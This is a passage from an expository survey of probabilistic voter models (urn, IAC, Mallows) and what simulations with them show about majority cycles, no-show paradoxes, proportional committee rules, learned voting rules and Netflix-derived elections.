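| 6 | 720 | 0.014 | 1.5% |
| 10 | 3,628,800 | 0.0000028 | 0.0003% |

With ten candidates, the urn starts with about 3.6 million balls, one for each ranking, so adding ten balls after each draw leaves the votes practically independent. An α of 0.42 would require adding about 1.5 million copies after each draw. An experimenter who varies the number of candidates should therefore normally hold α constant rather than a, so that the number of extra balls grows in proportion to the number of rankings.

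At α = 0 the urn never changes, and the model is IC. At a = 1, or α = 1/m!, it is IAC. A ranking that occurs n₁ times then contributes 1 × 2 × … × n₁ = n₁! to the numerator of the probability, which cancels the n₁! in the denominator of the count of possible orders. Every profile therefore has the same probability, which is 1/2,002 with three candidates and nine voters. The developers of prefsampling test their generator by checking that every profile turns up equally often at α = 1/m!.

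IAC therefore corresponds to a different α for each number of candidates: 0.167 with three, 0.042 with four and about 0.0000003 with ten. With ten candidates and 100 voters, fewer than one IAC election in 700 contains a copied ballot. The large differences between IC and IAC in studies of three candidates are thus a poor guide to elections with ten, where the two cultures are nearly the same.

### Generating votes without an urn

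No computer could store an urn for 20 candidates, which would start with more than two quintillion balls. Fortunately nobody needs to build one. Before the i-th draw, the urn contains the m! original balls and a extra balls for each of the i − 1 earlier voters. Drawing an original ball gives a uniformly random ranking. Drawing an extra ball gives a copy of the vote of a random earlier voter. So the i-th vote is a fresh random ranking with probability

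m! / (m! + (i − 1)a) = 1 / (1 + (i − 1)α),

and otherwise a copy of an earlier vote, with each earlier voter equally likely to be the one copied.

prefsampling uses this kind of method, though the two probabilities printed in its documentation do not add up to one. The correct ones are those above.

At α = 0.2, the second voter casts a fresh ranking with probability 0.83, the tenth with probability 0.36 and the hundredth with probability 0.05. Adding up these probabilities gives the expected number of fresh rankings:

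| α | Expected fresh rankings among 100 voters |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100 |
| 0.05 | 36 |
| 0.2 | 16 |
| 0.5 | 8 |
| 1 | 5 |

Most fresh draws come early. With 100 voters and α = 0.2, the expected number of fresh draws is 16, and about six of those come from the first ten voters. Increasing the electorate to 1,000 voters raises the expected number only to 27. With three or four candidates, there are fewer distinct ballots than fresh draws, because two fresh draws often produce the same ranking by chance.

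### Large electorates and the Dirichlet distribution

In a large Mallows electorate, the share of voters with each ranking is close to a value that the central ranking and φ determine in advance. In an urn electorate, the shares also converge as more people vote, but to values that differ from one election to the next. The early draws largely determine these values. If the first few voters agree, later voters are more likely to draw the same ranking, whereas by the thousandth draw one more vote hardly changes the mix of rankings in the urn.

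Berg showed that in large committees these shares follow a Dirichlet distribution, a standard distribution for random shares that add up to one. In the urn model, its density is proportional to the product of all the shares, each raised to the power 1/a − 1. With a = 1, which is IAC, the power is zero, so every division of a large electorate is equally likely. With a below 1, divisions in which all rankings have similar shares are more likely. With a above 1, the density is highest where a few rankings have nearly all the support and most have almost none.

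For three candidates, each ranking has an expected share of one sixth whatever the value of α. The standard deviation of that share is 8 percentage points at α = 0.05, 14 under IAC and 26 at α = 1.

One can also generate exactly the same elections by drawing a set of shares from the Dirichlet distribution and then drawing every voter independently according to those shares. Gehrlein and Lepelley note the special case of IAC, which gives the same results, for any number of voters, as picking the six probabilities uniformly at random and then drawing independent voters. So the urn model's votes can be explained by copying or, equally well, by voters making up their minds separately in a society whose divisions the experimenter did not know beforehand.

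Urn voters are independent once the shares are given. This helps with proofs because a question about a large urn electorate becomes a question about random shares. *Probability of a Condorcet Winner for Large Electorates*, by Caizergues, de Panafieu and colleagues, however, assumes that voters are independent and classes IAC and the other urn models as outside that framework.

### Blocs of identical ballots

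An urn electorate with many candidates consists of blocs of voters who rank all the candidates identically. The rankings of different blocs are independent, so if a large bloc ranks ten candidates A > B > C > … > J, the voters outside it are no more likely to favour A than to favour J. Two different blocs put a given pair of candidates in the same order half the time, as two random rankings would.

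Such profiles might arise if people followed complete voting instructions from unconnected groups. They do not describe an electorate where opinions vary gradually and many voters agree on the leading candidates but differ over the rest.

Mallows votes show nearly the opposite pattern. With ten candidates and a norm-φ of 0.5, a voter disagrees with the central ranking on a quarter of all candidate pairs on average, so the ballots are fairly similar. But two voters cast identical ballots with a probability of only about 1 in 105,000, and most elections with 100 voters contain no two identical ballots. In an urn election with α = 0.2, that probability is 1/6. Neither model produces the kind of agreement found in the other, so φ and α do not measure the same quantity.

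Bloc sizes affect tests of voting rules. The figures below are for elections with many candidates and, in the last column, many voters.

| α | Probability that two voters have identical ballots | Probability that one bloc is a majority |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 5% | almost 0% |
| 0.2 | 17% | 5% |
| 0.5 | 33% | 39% |
| 1 | 50% | 69% |

When one bloc is a majority, its favourite candidate wins under plurality, instant-runoff, Copeland, Kemeny and maximin. These rules must therefore agree in more than two thirds of large elections at α = 1. Borda can elect someone else because it also gives points for second and lower places. Unlike in the Mallows model, adding voters does not make the rules agree, but a high α can, by putting most voters in one bloc.

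### How contagion affects majority cycles

With three candidates and three voters, a cycle requires three different ballots, either A > B > C, B > C > A and C > A > B or the reverses of these. The urn formula gives the exact probability:

1 / [18(1 + α)(1 + 2α)].

This is 1/18 under IC and 1/28 under IAC, and it falls steadily as α increases, because a copied ballot makes a cycle impossible.

Researchers have also found exact probabilities for larger numbers of voters. Under IAC, with n voters and n odd, Gehrlein and Lepelley give the probability of a cycle as

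(n − 1)(n + 7) / [16(n + 2)(n + 4)].

That is 5.6% for nine voters and 6.1% for 21, and it tends to 1/16, or 6.25%. Under IC it tends more slowly to its limit of 1/4 − (3/2π) arcsin(1/3), or about 8.8%. The exact calculations in *Condorcet efficiencies under the maximal culture condition* (Gehrlein and Lepelley, 1999) imply 7.8% for nine voters and 8.4% for 21.

For other values of α, the probability of a cycle in a large electorate can be calculated from the Dirichlet limit. The actual votes will closely match the shares drawn for the electorate, so it has a cycle when those shares contain one. By symmetry, the probability of a cycle with three candidates is (3q − 1)/2, where q is the average of (2/π) arcsin √B and B follows a beta distribution (the two-share case of the Dirichlet) with parameters 1/(6α) and 1/(3α).

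| α | Cycles with three voters | Cycles in a large electorate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (IC) | 5.6% | 8.8% |
| 0.05 | 4.8% | 7.9% |
| 0.167 (IAC) | 3.6% | 6.25% |
| 0.2 | 3.3% | 5.8% |
| 0.5 | 1.9% | 3.4% |
| 1 | 0.9% | 1.7% |

At α = 1, cycles are about a fifth as common as under IC, so an experiment with three candidates will rarely produce Condorcet's paradox.

Gehrlein and Lepelley argue that dependence among voters must make cycles rarer, because cycle frequency drops from 8.8% under IC to 6.25% under IAC. Both models treat the candidates evenly, but the urn shows that IAC adds some dependence. They add that dependence is hard to separate from homogeneity, meaning how concentrated the voters are on a few rankings. The Dirichlet account suggests that the two cannot be separated for the urn, since the same elections arise from voters who copy one another and from independent voters in an uneven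 society. The calculation shows that uneven shares make cycles rarer, but it is not evidence that real voters have fewer cycles when they talk to each other.

### The worst-case theorem and its conditions

IC has the highest figure in the table. The theorem by Tsetlin and colleagues that IC maximises the probability of cycles does not imply this result, because it assumes that votes are drawn independently from one fixed culture. Urn votes meet that condition only at α = 0.

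Given its shares, a large urn electorate consists of such draws, but its cycles have a different cause. The cycles in the theorem depend on exact ties, which random shares from a Dirichlet distribution almost never produce. All the cycles in a large urn electorate with α above zero therefore come from shares that are themselves cyclic, which Tsetlin and colleagues exclude. Under IAC, one sixteenth of all possible sets of shares are cyclic. The urn figures have to come from a separate calculation, which shows that they are below the IC figure.

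Exact ties do not guarantee frequent cycles either. Gehrlein and Lepelley list cultures in which each ranking is as common as its reverse, so every pair of candidates is tied. The probability of a cycle ranges from 8.8% when all six rankings are equally common to zero when one ranking and its reverse are missing.

The theorem also requires an infinite electorate. Tsetlin and colleagues use a culture that produces cycles almost half the time in a finite electorate. Slightly more than half the population ranks A > B > C, slightly less than a quarter ranks C > A > B, and the same share ranks B > C > A. About three quarters of voters prefer A to B, and about three quarters prefer B to C, so samples of a reasonable size nearly always reproduce both majorities. But A's lead over C is tiny, so in samples too small to detect it, C beats A almost half the time, completing a cycle.

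The theorem allows voters to rank candidates as tied, so it covers an earlier simulation, cited by Tsetlin and colleagues, in which voters chose uniformly among all rankings with and without ties. Cycles occurred in 5.6% of elections with 1,000,001 voters. The researchers who ran the simulation thought this rate was lower than under IC because the preferences were more realistic. But the theorem shows that any departure from IC, realistic or not, would have lowered the rate, provided the new culture was not itself cyclic.

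### Contagion and Condorcet efficiency

Contagion changes how well voting rules find the Condorcet winner as well as how often there is one. Merlin, Tataru and Valognes (2000), in *On the likelihood of Condorcet’s profiles*, write that urn models prove that Condorcet efficiency rises with α. That is true of some rules only. The exact formulas collected by Gehrlein and Lepelley in 1999 give these limits for three candidates and a large electorate:

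| Rule | IC | IAC |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality | 75.7% | 88.1% |
| Antiplurality (fewest last places) | 75.7% | 63.0% |
| Instant-runoff | 96.3% | 96.9% |

Plurality gains 12 points and antiplurality loses 13, probably because of the blocs. When a large bloc votes A > B > C, it gives A a big lead in first places, and A is likely to be the Condorcet winner. Under antiplurality, the same bloc only hurts C, so the other voters decide between A and B, and they may well pick B.

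Under impartial culture (IC), plurality and antiplurality appear equally good at finding the Condorcet winner, but a small amount of contagion separates them by 25 points. The urn model with three candidates therefore favours rules that reward first places, and a ranking of rules based on it partly reflects the choice of culture.

### Single-peaked profiles

A profile is single-peaked if the candidates can be ordered along a line, such as from left to right, so that every voter's support declines on both sides of their favourite. Such profiles are important in voting theory because their pairwise majorities never form a cycle. The condition is also very restrictive. For a given order of five candidates, only 16 of the 120 possible rankings satisfy it, and with ten candidates only 512 of 3,628,800 do.

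Under IC, single-peaked profiles hardly ever occur. *On the Likelihood of Single-Peaked Preferences* shows that ten voters and five candidates produce one at most about once in nine million elections. For the urn model it proves a lower bound on the probability. At α = 1, with m candidates and n voters, the probability is at least

(1/n) × [1 + 2 ln(n − 1) × C / m!],

where C is the binomial coefficient "2m − 2 choose m − 1". A sharper but longer version of the bound covers other values of α and gives the following minimum probabilities:

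| Voters | Candidates | α = 0.5 | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 13% | 43% |
| 50 | 5 | 0.9% | 12% |
| 10 | 10 | 2% | 10% |
| 50 | 10 | 0.1% | 2.2% |

The proof adds the probabilities of three ways an urn profile can be single-peaked. All voters may cast the same ballot, which at α = 1 happens with probability at least 1/n. They may split between two rankings that are single-peaked along the same line. Or the profile may contain a ranking and its exact reverse, plus other ballots that fit between them. The proof leaves out other ways, so the true probabilities may be higher.

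C is the number of rankings that fit on a common line with any given ranking, including that ranking itself. With five candidates, 70 of the 120 rankings do, so an electorate with two blocs is more likely than not to be single-peaked. With ten candidates, only 48,620 of 3,628,800 do, or 1.3%, so unanimous elections make up nearly all of the guaranteed probability. For 50 voters at α = 1, they account for 2 of the 2.2 percentage points.

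The theorem therefore gives no reason to use the urn model to generate electorates with a left-right spectrum. Most single-peaked profiles the model produces have very few distinct ballots, and a unanimous profile is trivially single-peaked. *On the Likelihood of Single-Peaked Preferences* treats the high figures at α = 1 as a sign that this setting makes electorates extremely homogeneous. The raw number of copies also matters. With ten copies and ten voters, the lower bound is about one in 6,000 for five candidates and practically zero for ten.

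## What simulations with the two models have found about voting rules

Simulations with the Mallows and urn models can show how a voting rule responds when voters become more alike, because the experimenter sets the amount of agreement and can hold everything else fixed. How often something happens in real elections remains unknown, since nobody knows which φ or α, if any, describes a real electorate. Some results have held under every model researchers tried. Others reverse when the model changes, sometimes only because the same φ or number of copies produces a different amount of agreement when there are more candidates.

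### Voters who gain by staying at home

Under some voting rules, a voter can get a better result by not voting. This is the no-show paradox. Suppose eight people vote on three candidates:

| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 4 | B > A > C |
| 3 | A > C > B |
| 1 | C > B > A |

Black's rule elects the Condorcet winner if there is one and the Borda winner otherwise. B beats A by 5 to 3 but ties with C, so there is no Condorcet winner, and A wins with 10 Borda points to B's 9. If the voter who ranks C > B > A stays home, B beats both rivals by 4 to 3 and wins. That voter prefers B to A, so voting gave them a worse result.

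Every rule that always elects the Condorcet winner has this flaw in some profiles. Brandt, Hofbauer and Strobel (2019), in *Exploring the No-Show Paradox for Condorcet Extensions*, measured how often it arises under six such rules. Besides Black's rule, Copeland and maximin, they tested three others:

- Baldwin's rule eliminates the candidate with the lowest Borda score, recalculates the scores and repeats.
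- Nanson's rule does the same but eliminates everyone with an average or below-average score in each round.
- Tideman's rule elects the candidate whose pairwise defeats add up to the smallest total margin.

For each model and each number of voters, Brandt and colleagues drew a million profiles and counted those in which at least one voter could gain by abstaining. They used φ = 0.8 for the Mallows model and ten copies for the urn. With four candidates they went up to 1,000 voters, and the highest rates at any size were:

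| Rule | IC (α = 0) | IAC (α = 0.042) | Urn (α = 0.42) | Mallows (φ = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copeland | 7.0% | 5.5% | 2.1% | 4.1% |
| Black | 3.9% | 3.7% | 2.3% | 3.2% |
| Baldwin | 3.9% | 3.1% | 0.8% | 2.1% |
| Nanson | 3.6% | 2.8% | 0.7% | 2.2% |
| Maximin | 1.0% | 0.6% | 0.1% | 0.5% |
| Tideman | 0.8% | 0.7% | 0.3% | 0.6% |

The paradox becomes rarer under all six rules as contagion (α) increases across the first three columns. Copying probably has this effect because it makes lopsided majorities more common, so one voter can change the winner in fewer elections. Under maximin and Tideman's rule, a single voter provably cannot gain by abstaining when a Condorcet winner exists.

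Tideman's rule and maximin had the lowest rates in every column. They also had the lowest rates under a fifth model, which places voters and candidates at random in a square and assumes that voters prefer nearer candidates. Of the two, maximin had the lower rate under every model except IC.

### The ranking of rules with 30 candidates

With 30 candidates and up to 200 voters, the paradox was much more common under some models, and the rules came out in a very different order:

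| Rule | IC, IAC and urn | Mallows (φ = 0.8) | Spatial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 5% | 9.9% | 7.7% |
| Tideman | 16% | 4.1% | 2.4% |
| Maximin | 28% | 3.0% | 2.3% |
| Copeland | 31% | 6.3% | 4.3% |
| Nanson | 35% | 3.4% | 2.4% |
| Baldwin | 35% | 5.7% | 2.5% |

Black's rule has the lowest rate in the first column and the highest in the other two. Brandt and colleagues explain this by how often a Condorcet winner exists or nearly exists. This is uncommon under IC with 30 candidates and few voters, so Black's rule usually elects the Borda winner, and abstaining never helps a voter under the Borda rule. Mallows and spatial electorates more often have, or nearly have, a Condorcet winner. A single abstention can then switch Black's rule from one method to the other, as it did with the eight voters above.

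For a committee choosing among 30 options, simulations under IC and under the Mallows model would therefore support opposite conclusions about Black's rule. The paper describes the order of the rules as "roughly reversed". The reversal is only rough because Copeland does fairly badly throughout.

With four candidates, the urn produced less of the paradox than the Mallows model under every rule. With 30, it produced far more under every rule except Black's, but only because ten copies are negligible with so many candidates. The contagion disappeared and the urn gave the same results as IC, so the results for 30 candidates can't be used to judge the effect of contagion.

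The Mallows electorates changed in the opposite direction. With φ fixed at 0.8, norm-φ falls from 0.84 with four candidates to 0.41 with 30, so the comparison mixes the effects of more candidates and greater agreement among voters.

### How much the no-show figures prove

Sampling error is not the main worry with these figures. For IAC with few candidates, Brandt and colleagues also counted the affected profiles exactly, and the simulations matched these counts almost perfectly. Under Copeland with three candidates, for example, the paradox peaks at 13 voters, where it affects 140 of the 8,568 equally likely profiles, or 1.63%. Their formula shows that the rate falls in larger electorates, to about 0.06% with 1,001 voters.

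Choosing a culture is the harder problem. Brandt and colleagues checked all 315 complete, tie-free profiles then in PrefLib. Two allowed a voter to gain by abstaining under Black's rule, and one did under each of Copeland, Baldwin and Nanson. None did under maximin or Tideman's rule, which fits the low rates for those two rules with four candidates but can't show which model is closest to reality. Even if the true rate for maximin were 1%, the highest figure in the four-candidate table, 315 random elections would contain no case about 4% of the time. PrefLib's profiles are also not a random sample of elections, and Brandt and colleagues say that meaningful conclusions would require much more data.

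### Votes that defeat the voter's own favourite

Staying at home can help a voter without their first choice being involved. Holliday and Pacuit (2021), in *Measuring Violations of Positive Involvement in Voting*, studied the more striking case in which a new voter makes a winning candidate lose by ranking that candidate first. They give an example for Baldwin's rule that starts with six voters:

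| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 2 | C > B > D > A |
| 1 | B > A > D > C |
| 1 | D > A > C > B |
| 1 | D > B > A > C |
| 1 | A > C > B > D |

A has the lowest Borda score and goes out first, followed by D. C then beats B by 4 to 2 and wins. A seventh voter then arrives and votes C > A > B > D. This ballot's second place raises A's score enough that D goes out first instead, followed by B. In the last round A beats C by 4 to 3.

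A rule satisfies positive involvement if voting can never make a voter's first choice lose. Plurality, Borda, instant-runoff and maximin satisfy it, while Baldwin, Nanson, Copeland, Kemeny and ranked pairs do not. Under maximin, some voter could gain by abstaining in up to 28% of the 30-candidate IC profiles, but because maximin satisfies positive involvement, none of those voters had made their first choice lose by voting.

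Violations become rarer in large electorates because one voter seldom changes the outcome. Holliday and Pacuit argue that the raw frequency is therefore a poor guide, and they add two other measures. One counts only the profiles in which the rule under test elects a different candidate from a rule that satisfies positive involvement, since the choice between the two rules matters only in those profiles.

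The other measure is the probability that a new voter knocks out a winner whom they rank first, divided by the probability that a new voter with a random ranking knocks out that winner. This ratio is zero for rules that satisfy positive involvement. A ratio of one would mean that ranking a candidate first gives that candidate no protection.

The simulations used 50,000 profiles drawn under IC for each combination of settings, half with an even number of voters and half with an odd number. Violations increased with the number of candidates and, beyond about 20 voters, decreased with the number of voters. The rates were much higher among disagreements alone. The ratios were also surprisingly high for several rules, especially with more candidates. The worst results were for Coombs, which repeatedly eliminates the candidate with the most last places, and for Top Cycle, which elects the smallest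 group whose members all beat everyone outside it.

Holliday and Pacuit then repeated the ratio test for five candidates with IAC, an urn model with ten copies, and an even mixture of two Mallows groups with opposite central rankings and φ = 0.8. The high ratios remained, so they were not due to IC alone.

However, these are fairly mild departures from IC. With five candidates, ten copies amount to an α of only 0.083. In each Mallows group, a third of voters even rank the last candidate of the central ranking above the first. The two opposite groups also cancel out, so every pair of candidates is tied in expectation, as under IC. The test therefore doesn't show whether the ratios would stay high in an electorate with a clear favourite.

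The way violations are counted can affect the results as much as the choice of model. In Holliday and Pacuit's IC simulations, the probability that a randomly chosen new voter causes a violation was roughly a tenth of the probability that a profile contains at least one voter who does. The no-show percentages measure the second probability, so they overstate the risk to any particular voter.

### Approximating proportional committees

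Some voting rules elect a committee in which each voter has a representative. The Chamberlin–Courant rule matches every voter with the committee member they rank highest and picks the committee with the highest total satisfaction, usually measured in Borda points. Monroe's rule adds the condition that every member represents about the same number of voters.

Both rules are hard to compute. The number of possible committees grows from 120 when choosing three candidates out of ten to about 3 × 10²⁵ when choosing 30 out of 100. Skowron, Faliszewski and Slinko (2013), in *Achieving Fully Proportional Representation*, found that a standard solver could not finish a Monroe election with 200 voters, 30 candidates and nine seats within a day. They therefore tested faster methods that look for a good committee without guaranteeing the best one.

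A simple method for Monroe's rule fills one seat at a time. With 100 voters and three seats, it finds the candidate who would most satisfy some group of about 33 voters, assigns that candidate to the group, and repeats the search among the remaining voters. A better version keeps the 15 most promising partial committees at every step and reassigns the voters among the chosen candidates at the end.

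The tests used profiles generated from IC, an urn with α = 0.05, and a mixture of five Mallows models with random central rankings, dispersions and group sizes. Skowron and colleagues chose a low α because they thought the much higher values in earlier studies by McCabe-Dansted and Slinko and by Walsh made the votes too strongly correlated. The bloc calculations for the urn give this view some support, since one bloc usually has a majority at α = 1.

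They also used four sources of real rankings:

- Sushi preferences came from two surveys of 5,000 people each. In one, people ranked ten types of sushi, and in the other they ranked ten out of 100.
- Film rankings came from the Netflix ratings. For each of 50 profiles, the authors picked 300 films at random and the 10,000 users who had rated the most of them.
- Course preferences came from 120 students choosing among six university courses.
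- Figure-skating rankings came from 48 competitions with nine judges each.

The study filled gaps in incomplete rankings using the rankings of similar voters. It ran 500 elections for each source and committee size, normally with 100 voters, ten candidates, and three or six seats.

The results hardly depended on the data source. The simplest Monroe method reached between 94% and 99% of the best possible satisfaction, and the better version found an optimal committee almost every time. The main exceptions came from the skating data, which had only nine voters. For instance, choosing the best of 100 random committees gave 88% of the best possible satisfaction in six-seat Monroe elections with skating data and at least 98% with every other source.

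Worst-case theory would not have predicted such good results. For K seats and m candidates, Skowron, Faliszewski and Slinko's *Achieving Fully Proportional Representation is Easy in Practice* (2013), an earlier version of these experiments, gives the simplest method's guaranteed share of perfect satisfaction as

1 − (K − 1) / (2(m − 1)) − (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/K) / K,

where perfect satisfaction means that every voter gets their first choice. With ten candidates and three seats, this is only 28%. In the experiments, the method averaged at least 80% on every source. Agreement across such different sources is good evidence that the method works well on ordinary profiles, though it can't rule out bad cases elsewhere.

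### Where real and generated votes differed

The methods came about equally close to the best committee on every source, but that committee satisfied the voters better on some sources than on others. The table shows the share of perfect satisfaction that the better Monroe method achieved. Since this method was nearly optimal, the differences come from the voters, not the method.

| Source | Three seats | Six seats |
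|---|---|---|
| IC | 85% | 95% |
| Urn (α = 0.05) | 86% | 95% |
| Mallows mixture | 88% | 94% |
| Sushi, ten types | 90% | 96% |
| Sushi, 100 types | 89% | 93% |
| Netflix | 92% | 89% |
| Skating | 97% | 92% |

With three seats, voters were easier to satisfy in the real elections than in the generated ones. With six seats, the Netflix elections had the lowest satisfaction of all, probably because many users like the same films. In a three-seat election, a popular film can represent a third of the voters, which suits voters with shared tastes. With six seats it can represent only a sixth, so many of its fans must accept another film. Under IC, support is spread evenly, and extra seats mostly give voters more choice.

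The limit on group sizes seems to cause the reversal, because the reversal does not occur under Chamberlin–Courant, which has no such limit. Under that rule, the best committees gave Netflix voters 97% of perfect satisfaction with three seats and 99% with six.

Real and generated votes also gave different results when voters ranked only their top few candidates. Skowron and colleagues tested this with 1,000 voters and either 20 or 100 candidates, cutting off each ballot after a given number of places. In small elections with generated votes, the methods needed about the top 40% of each ballot to reach their best results, compared with about 8% for Netflix rankings. For 20 candidates, that is eight places compared with one or two.

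### Rules learned from generated profiles

Researchers also use these models to train neural networks to act as voting rules, so the choice of model affects both training and testing. In *Learning How to Vote with Principles*, Hornischer and Terzopoulou (2025) used IC, Mallows, urn and two-dimensional spatial profiles. They drew the Mallows and urn parameters at random. The urn parameter α averaged 0.8, which means strong contagion.

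Their first experiment trained networks to imitate plurality, Borda and Copeland in elections with up to 77 voters and seven candidates. Under IC, one network gave the same winners as plurality in 95.4% of elections. Plurality always satisfies neutrality, the principle that renaming the candidates should change only the winner's name, but the network violated it in 19.5% of profiles. The networks also combined high accuracy with poor neutrality for the other rules and under the other three models.

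The two percentages are not directly comparable, because the neutrality test tried 50 renamings of each profile and counted the profile as a violation if any of them failed. If a 4.6% error rate applied independently to each renaming, about nine profiles in ten would fail. The network's mistakes must therefore be concentrated in a minority of profiles.

In another experiment, Hornischer and Terzopoulou trained networks to satisfy voting principles rather than copy existing rules. The most successful network was trained to elect Condorcet winners, to avoid any candidate whom every voter ranks below some other candidate, and always to name a winner. They compared it with 16 known rules on five principles, including neutrality and the election of Condorcet winners, in elections with up to 55 voters and five candidates.

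Under IC the learned rule averaged 87.6%, compared with 81.8% for Plurality, 85.6% for Copeland and 86.5% for Borda. Among the existing rules, the highest average was 88.6%, for Stable Voting, a recent method that always elects the Condorcet winner. With only 400 test profiles per principle, a one-point gap could easily be due to chance, and the learned rule scored higher than Stable Voting when the results were averaged over five rounds of testing. The learned rule also came first under the spatial model, but not under the Mallows or urn models. Whether it is the best rule thus depends on the culture, even though each network was tested on the same kind of profiles it was trained on.

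The learned rule was clearly different from existing ones. It disagreed with the most similar known rule in about 9% of IC profiles, 8% of spatial profiles and 11% of both Mallows and urn profiles. For comparison, Borda and Copeland gave different results in 14% of IC profiles. The high urn figure is surprising because, with so much contagion, one bloc often has a majority, and most known rules then elect the same candidate. Some of the disagreements may therefore be the network's mistakes rather than signs of a useful new rule.

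### How often committee rules break their principles

*What Voting Rules Actually Do* reports a similar experiment with rules that elect committees. Its authors, Caiata, Armstrong and Larson, checked 13 principles, such as that a committee should include any candidate whom a majority ranks first. They generated 25,000 profiles of 50 voters from each distribution for every combination of five to seven candidates and every possible committee size. With seven candidates, the average violation rates were:

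| Rule | Average violation rate |
|---|---|
| Lowest possible | 0.9% |
| Learned rule | 1.7% |
| Borda (highest scores win seats) | 2.1% |
| STV | 4.8% |
| Plurality (most first places win seats) | 9.9% |
| Monroe | 13.0% |
| Chamberlin–Courant (approval version) | 19.5% |
| Random committee | 23.7% |

Borda does well for such a simple rule. On the whole, it violated even the principles about fair representation less often than Monroe and Chamberlin–Courant, which are designed for proportional representation.

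These averages depend on the mix of models, though. Eight of the 16 distributions in the study are versions of the spatial model, and these gave similar results. The spatial model therefore makes up half of each average, while the Mallows and urn models contribute one sixteenth each.

The results differed greatly between models. Under IC and IAC, even the worst committees broke few principles. All candidates have similar support in such elections, so almost any committee is defensible, and a low violation rate under IC is weak evidence in a rule's favour. A bad committee can break many more principles when all voters agree, or when they all rank one group of candidates above another, and most rules had higher violation rates in those elections.

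Details of how profiles are generated can also affect the results. One of the principles, local stability, forbids leaving out a candidate whom a large enough group of voters prefers to every committee member. The study generated single-peaked profiles by two methods, and many rules often violated local stability under one method but never under the other.

The learned rule did much worse on real votes than on generated profiles, where its violation rate was about a fourteenth of the rate for random committees. On real rankings from PrefLib, networks trained on an even mixture of all 16 distributions had an average violation rate of 10.2%, about a third of the 30.3% for random committees. The paper attributes the weaker performance to differences between the real rankings and the training mixture.

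## How Netflix ratings are turned into elections and how voting rules perform on them

Netflix released 100,480,507 film ratings for the Netflix Prize, a competition to improve its recommendation system. The ratings range from one to five stars and come from 480,189 users and 17,770 films. They are real opinions but not rankings, so a researcher creates an election by choosing a few films, finding users who rated all of them, and converting each user's stars into a ranking. The average user rated about 209 films, or 1.2% of the total, so most sets of films have few raters in common.

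### Why users might rate honestly

Mattei, Forshee and Goldsmith, in *An Empirical Study of Voting Rules and Manipulation with Large Datasets*, argue that Netflix ratings are more sincere than most preference data. Users who rate truthfully get better recommendations, while survey respondents usually gain nothing by answering truthfully. Netflix users also have no reason to vote tactically, because their ratings don't elect a winner. Sincere ratings are useful for studying manipulation, which requires voters' true preferences as a starting point. Ballots from political elections may already include tactical votes.

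Netflix users have an incentive to rate films according to what they want recommended, which differs from reporting how good a film was. Someone who admired a harrowing war film but never wants to see another might give it two stars. Sincere ratings can also be careless, since little depends on whether a film gets three stars or four. Netflix also never asked users to compare films, so researchers infer the comparisons from separate ratings that a user may have given years apart.

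### Two ways to turn stars into rankings

Suppose a user gives films A and B five stars and film C three. The user likes C least but hasn't indicated a preference between A and B.

Mattei and colleagues count only users who gave every film in the set a different number of stars, so they exclude a user who rated A and B equally and C lower. François Durand, who studies how groups of voters can manipulate elections, keeps this user and breaks the tie by adding a tiny random number to each rating. The resulting vote ranks either A or B first, with equal probability, and C last. Durand drops only users who gave all the films the same rating.

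| Stars for A, B and C | Strict orders only | Ties broken at random |
|---|---|---|
| 5, 4, 3 | A > B > C | A > B > C |
| 5, 5, 3 | No vote | A > B > C or B > A > C |
| 5, 3, 3 | No vote | A > B > C or A > C > B |
| 4, 4, 4 | No vote | No vote |

The strict method adds no made-up preferences, but it loses information. A user who rates films A, B and C as 5, 3 and 3 clearly prefers A but gets no vote. Random tie-breaking keeps A in first place but adds a preference between B and C that the user never expressed.

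The two methods can also produce different majorities. Suppose 300 users rate A above B, 200 rate B above A, and 500 rate them equally. If we count only users with a preference, A gets 60% of the vote. If we break ties at random, A gets about 55%. Random tie-breaking shrinks the margin but rarely changes the winner in a large electorate.

Mattei and colleagues divided the 17,770 Netflix films at random into ten groups of 1,777 and checked every set of three films within each group, about 9.3 billion sets. They kept a set if at least 350 users had ranked its films without ties. Tideman and Plassmann had earlier used this threshold because they considered 350 votes enough to remove random noise, though Mattei and colleagues call it somewhat arbitrary. About one set in 670 passed, leaving 14,003,522 three-film elections. Adding a fourth film to these sets and applying the same threshold produced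 11,362,358 four-film elections. Half of the three-film elections have fewer than about 600 votes, but the largest has 24,670.

In *Why Instant-Runoff Voting Is So Resilient to Coalitional Manipulation*, Durand (2025) starts with the film that has the most ratings, then repeatedly adds the film that shares the most raters with all those already chosen. Once the set is complete, Durand removes its films and starts again, as long as each new election has at least 1,000 voters. Repeating this for every number of films from three to 11 gives 2,243 elections with between 1,000 and 91,880 voters. Durand uses five versions of each, breaking ties at random each time, for a total of 11,215. The extra versions reduce the effect of chance in breaking ties but add no new opinions.

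### Cycles and Condorcet winners

Majority cycles are extremely rare in both collections. Mattei and colleagues found 6,621 among their 14.0 million three-film elections, about one in 2,100, which is far below even the 6.25% for large electorates under IAC. With four films, cycles of any kind occurred in less than 0.4% of elections in every group. Many of these cycles involved only the lower-placed films, so those elections still had a Condorcet winner.

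Mattei and colleagues also write that over 80% of their elections have a Condorcet winner, which seems low given these counts. A three-candidate election without pairwise ties either has a Condorcet winner or contains a cycle, so the figure should be close to 100%. The tables in *Decision Making Under Uncertainty* (Mattei 2012), a doctoral thesis using the same elections, show a Condorcet winner in 99.6% of the three-film elections and 99.1% of the four-film ones. The three-film elections without a Condorcet winner still outnumber the cycles by more than seven to one, presumably because of exact ties between leading films.

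Durand's profiles give nearly the same result, with a Condorcet winner in 99.30%, even though they include users who could not separate some of the films. This matters because Mattei and colleagues require strict orders, which they note could make Condorcet winners more common by favouring films that users find easy to tell apart. Ratings of musical artists show a similar pattern. Hansen, in *The Random Pairs Voting Rule*, built seven-candidate elections from Yahoo! users' ratings and found few without a single Condorcet winner.

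With so few cycles, other paradoxes disappear too. When there is no Condorcet winner, maximin can elect a Condorcet loser, a candidate who loses to every other candidate in pairwise comparison. So can Young's rule, which elects the candidate who becomes the Condorcet winner after the fewest voters are removed, and Dodgson's rule, which elects the candidate who becomes the Condorcet winner after the fewest swaps of neighbouring candidates on the ballots. Brandt and colleagues checked 11 million of the Netflix elections for their study of voting paradoxes, and none of the three rules elected a Condorcet loser.

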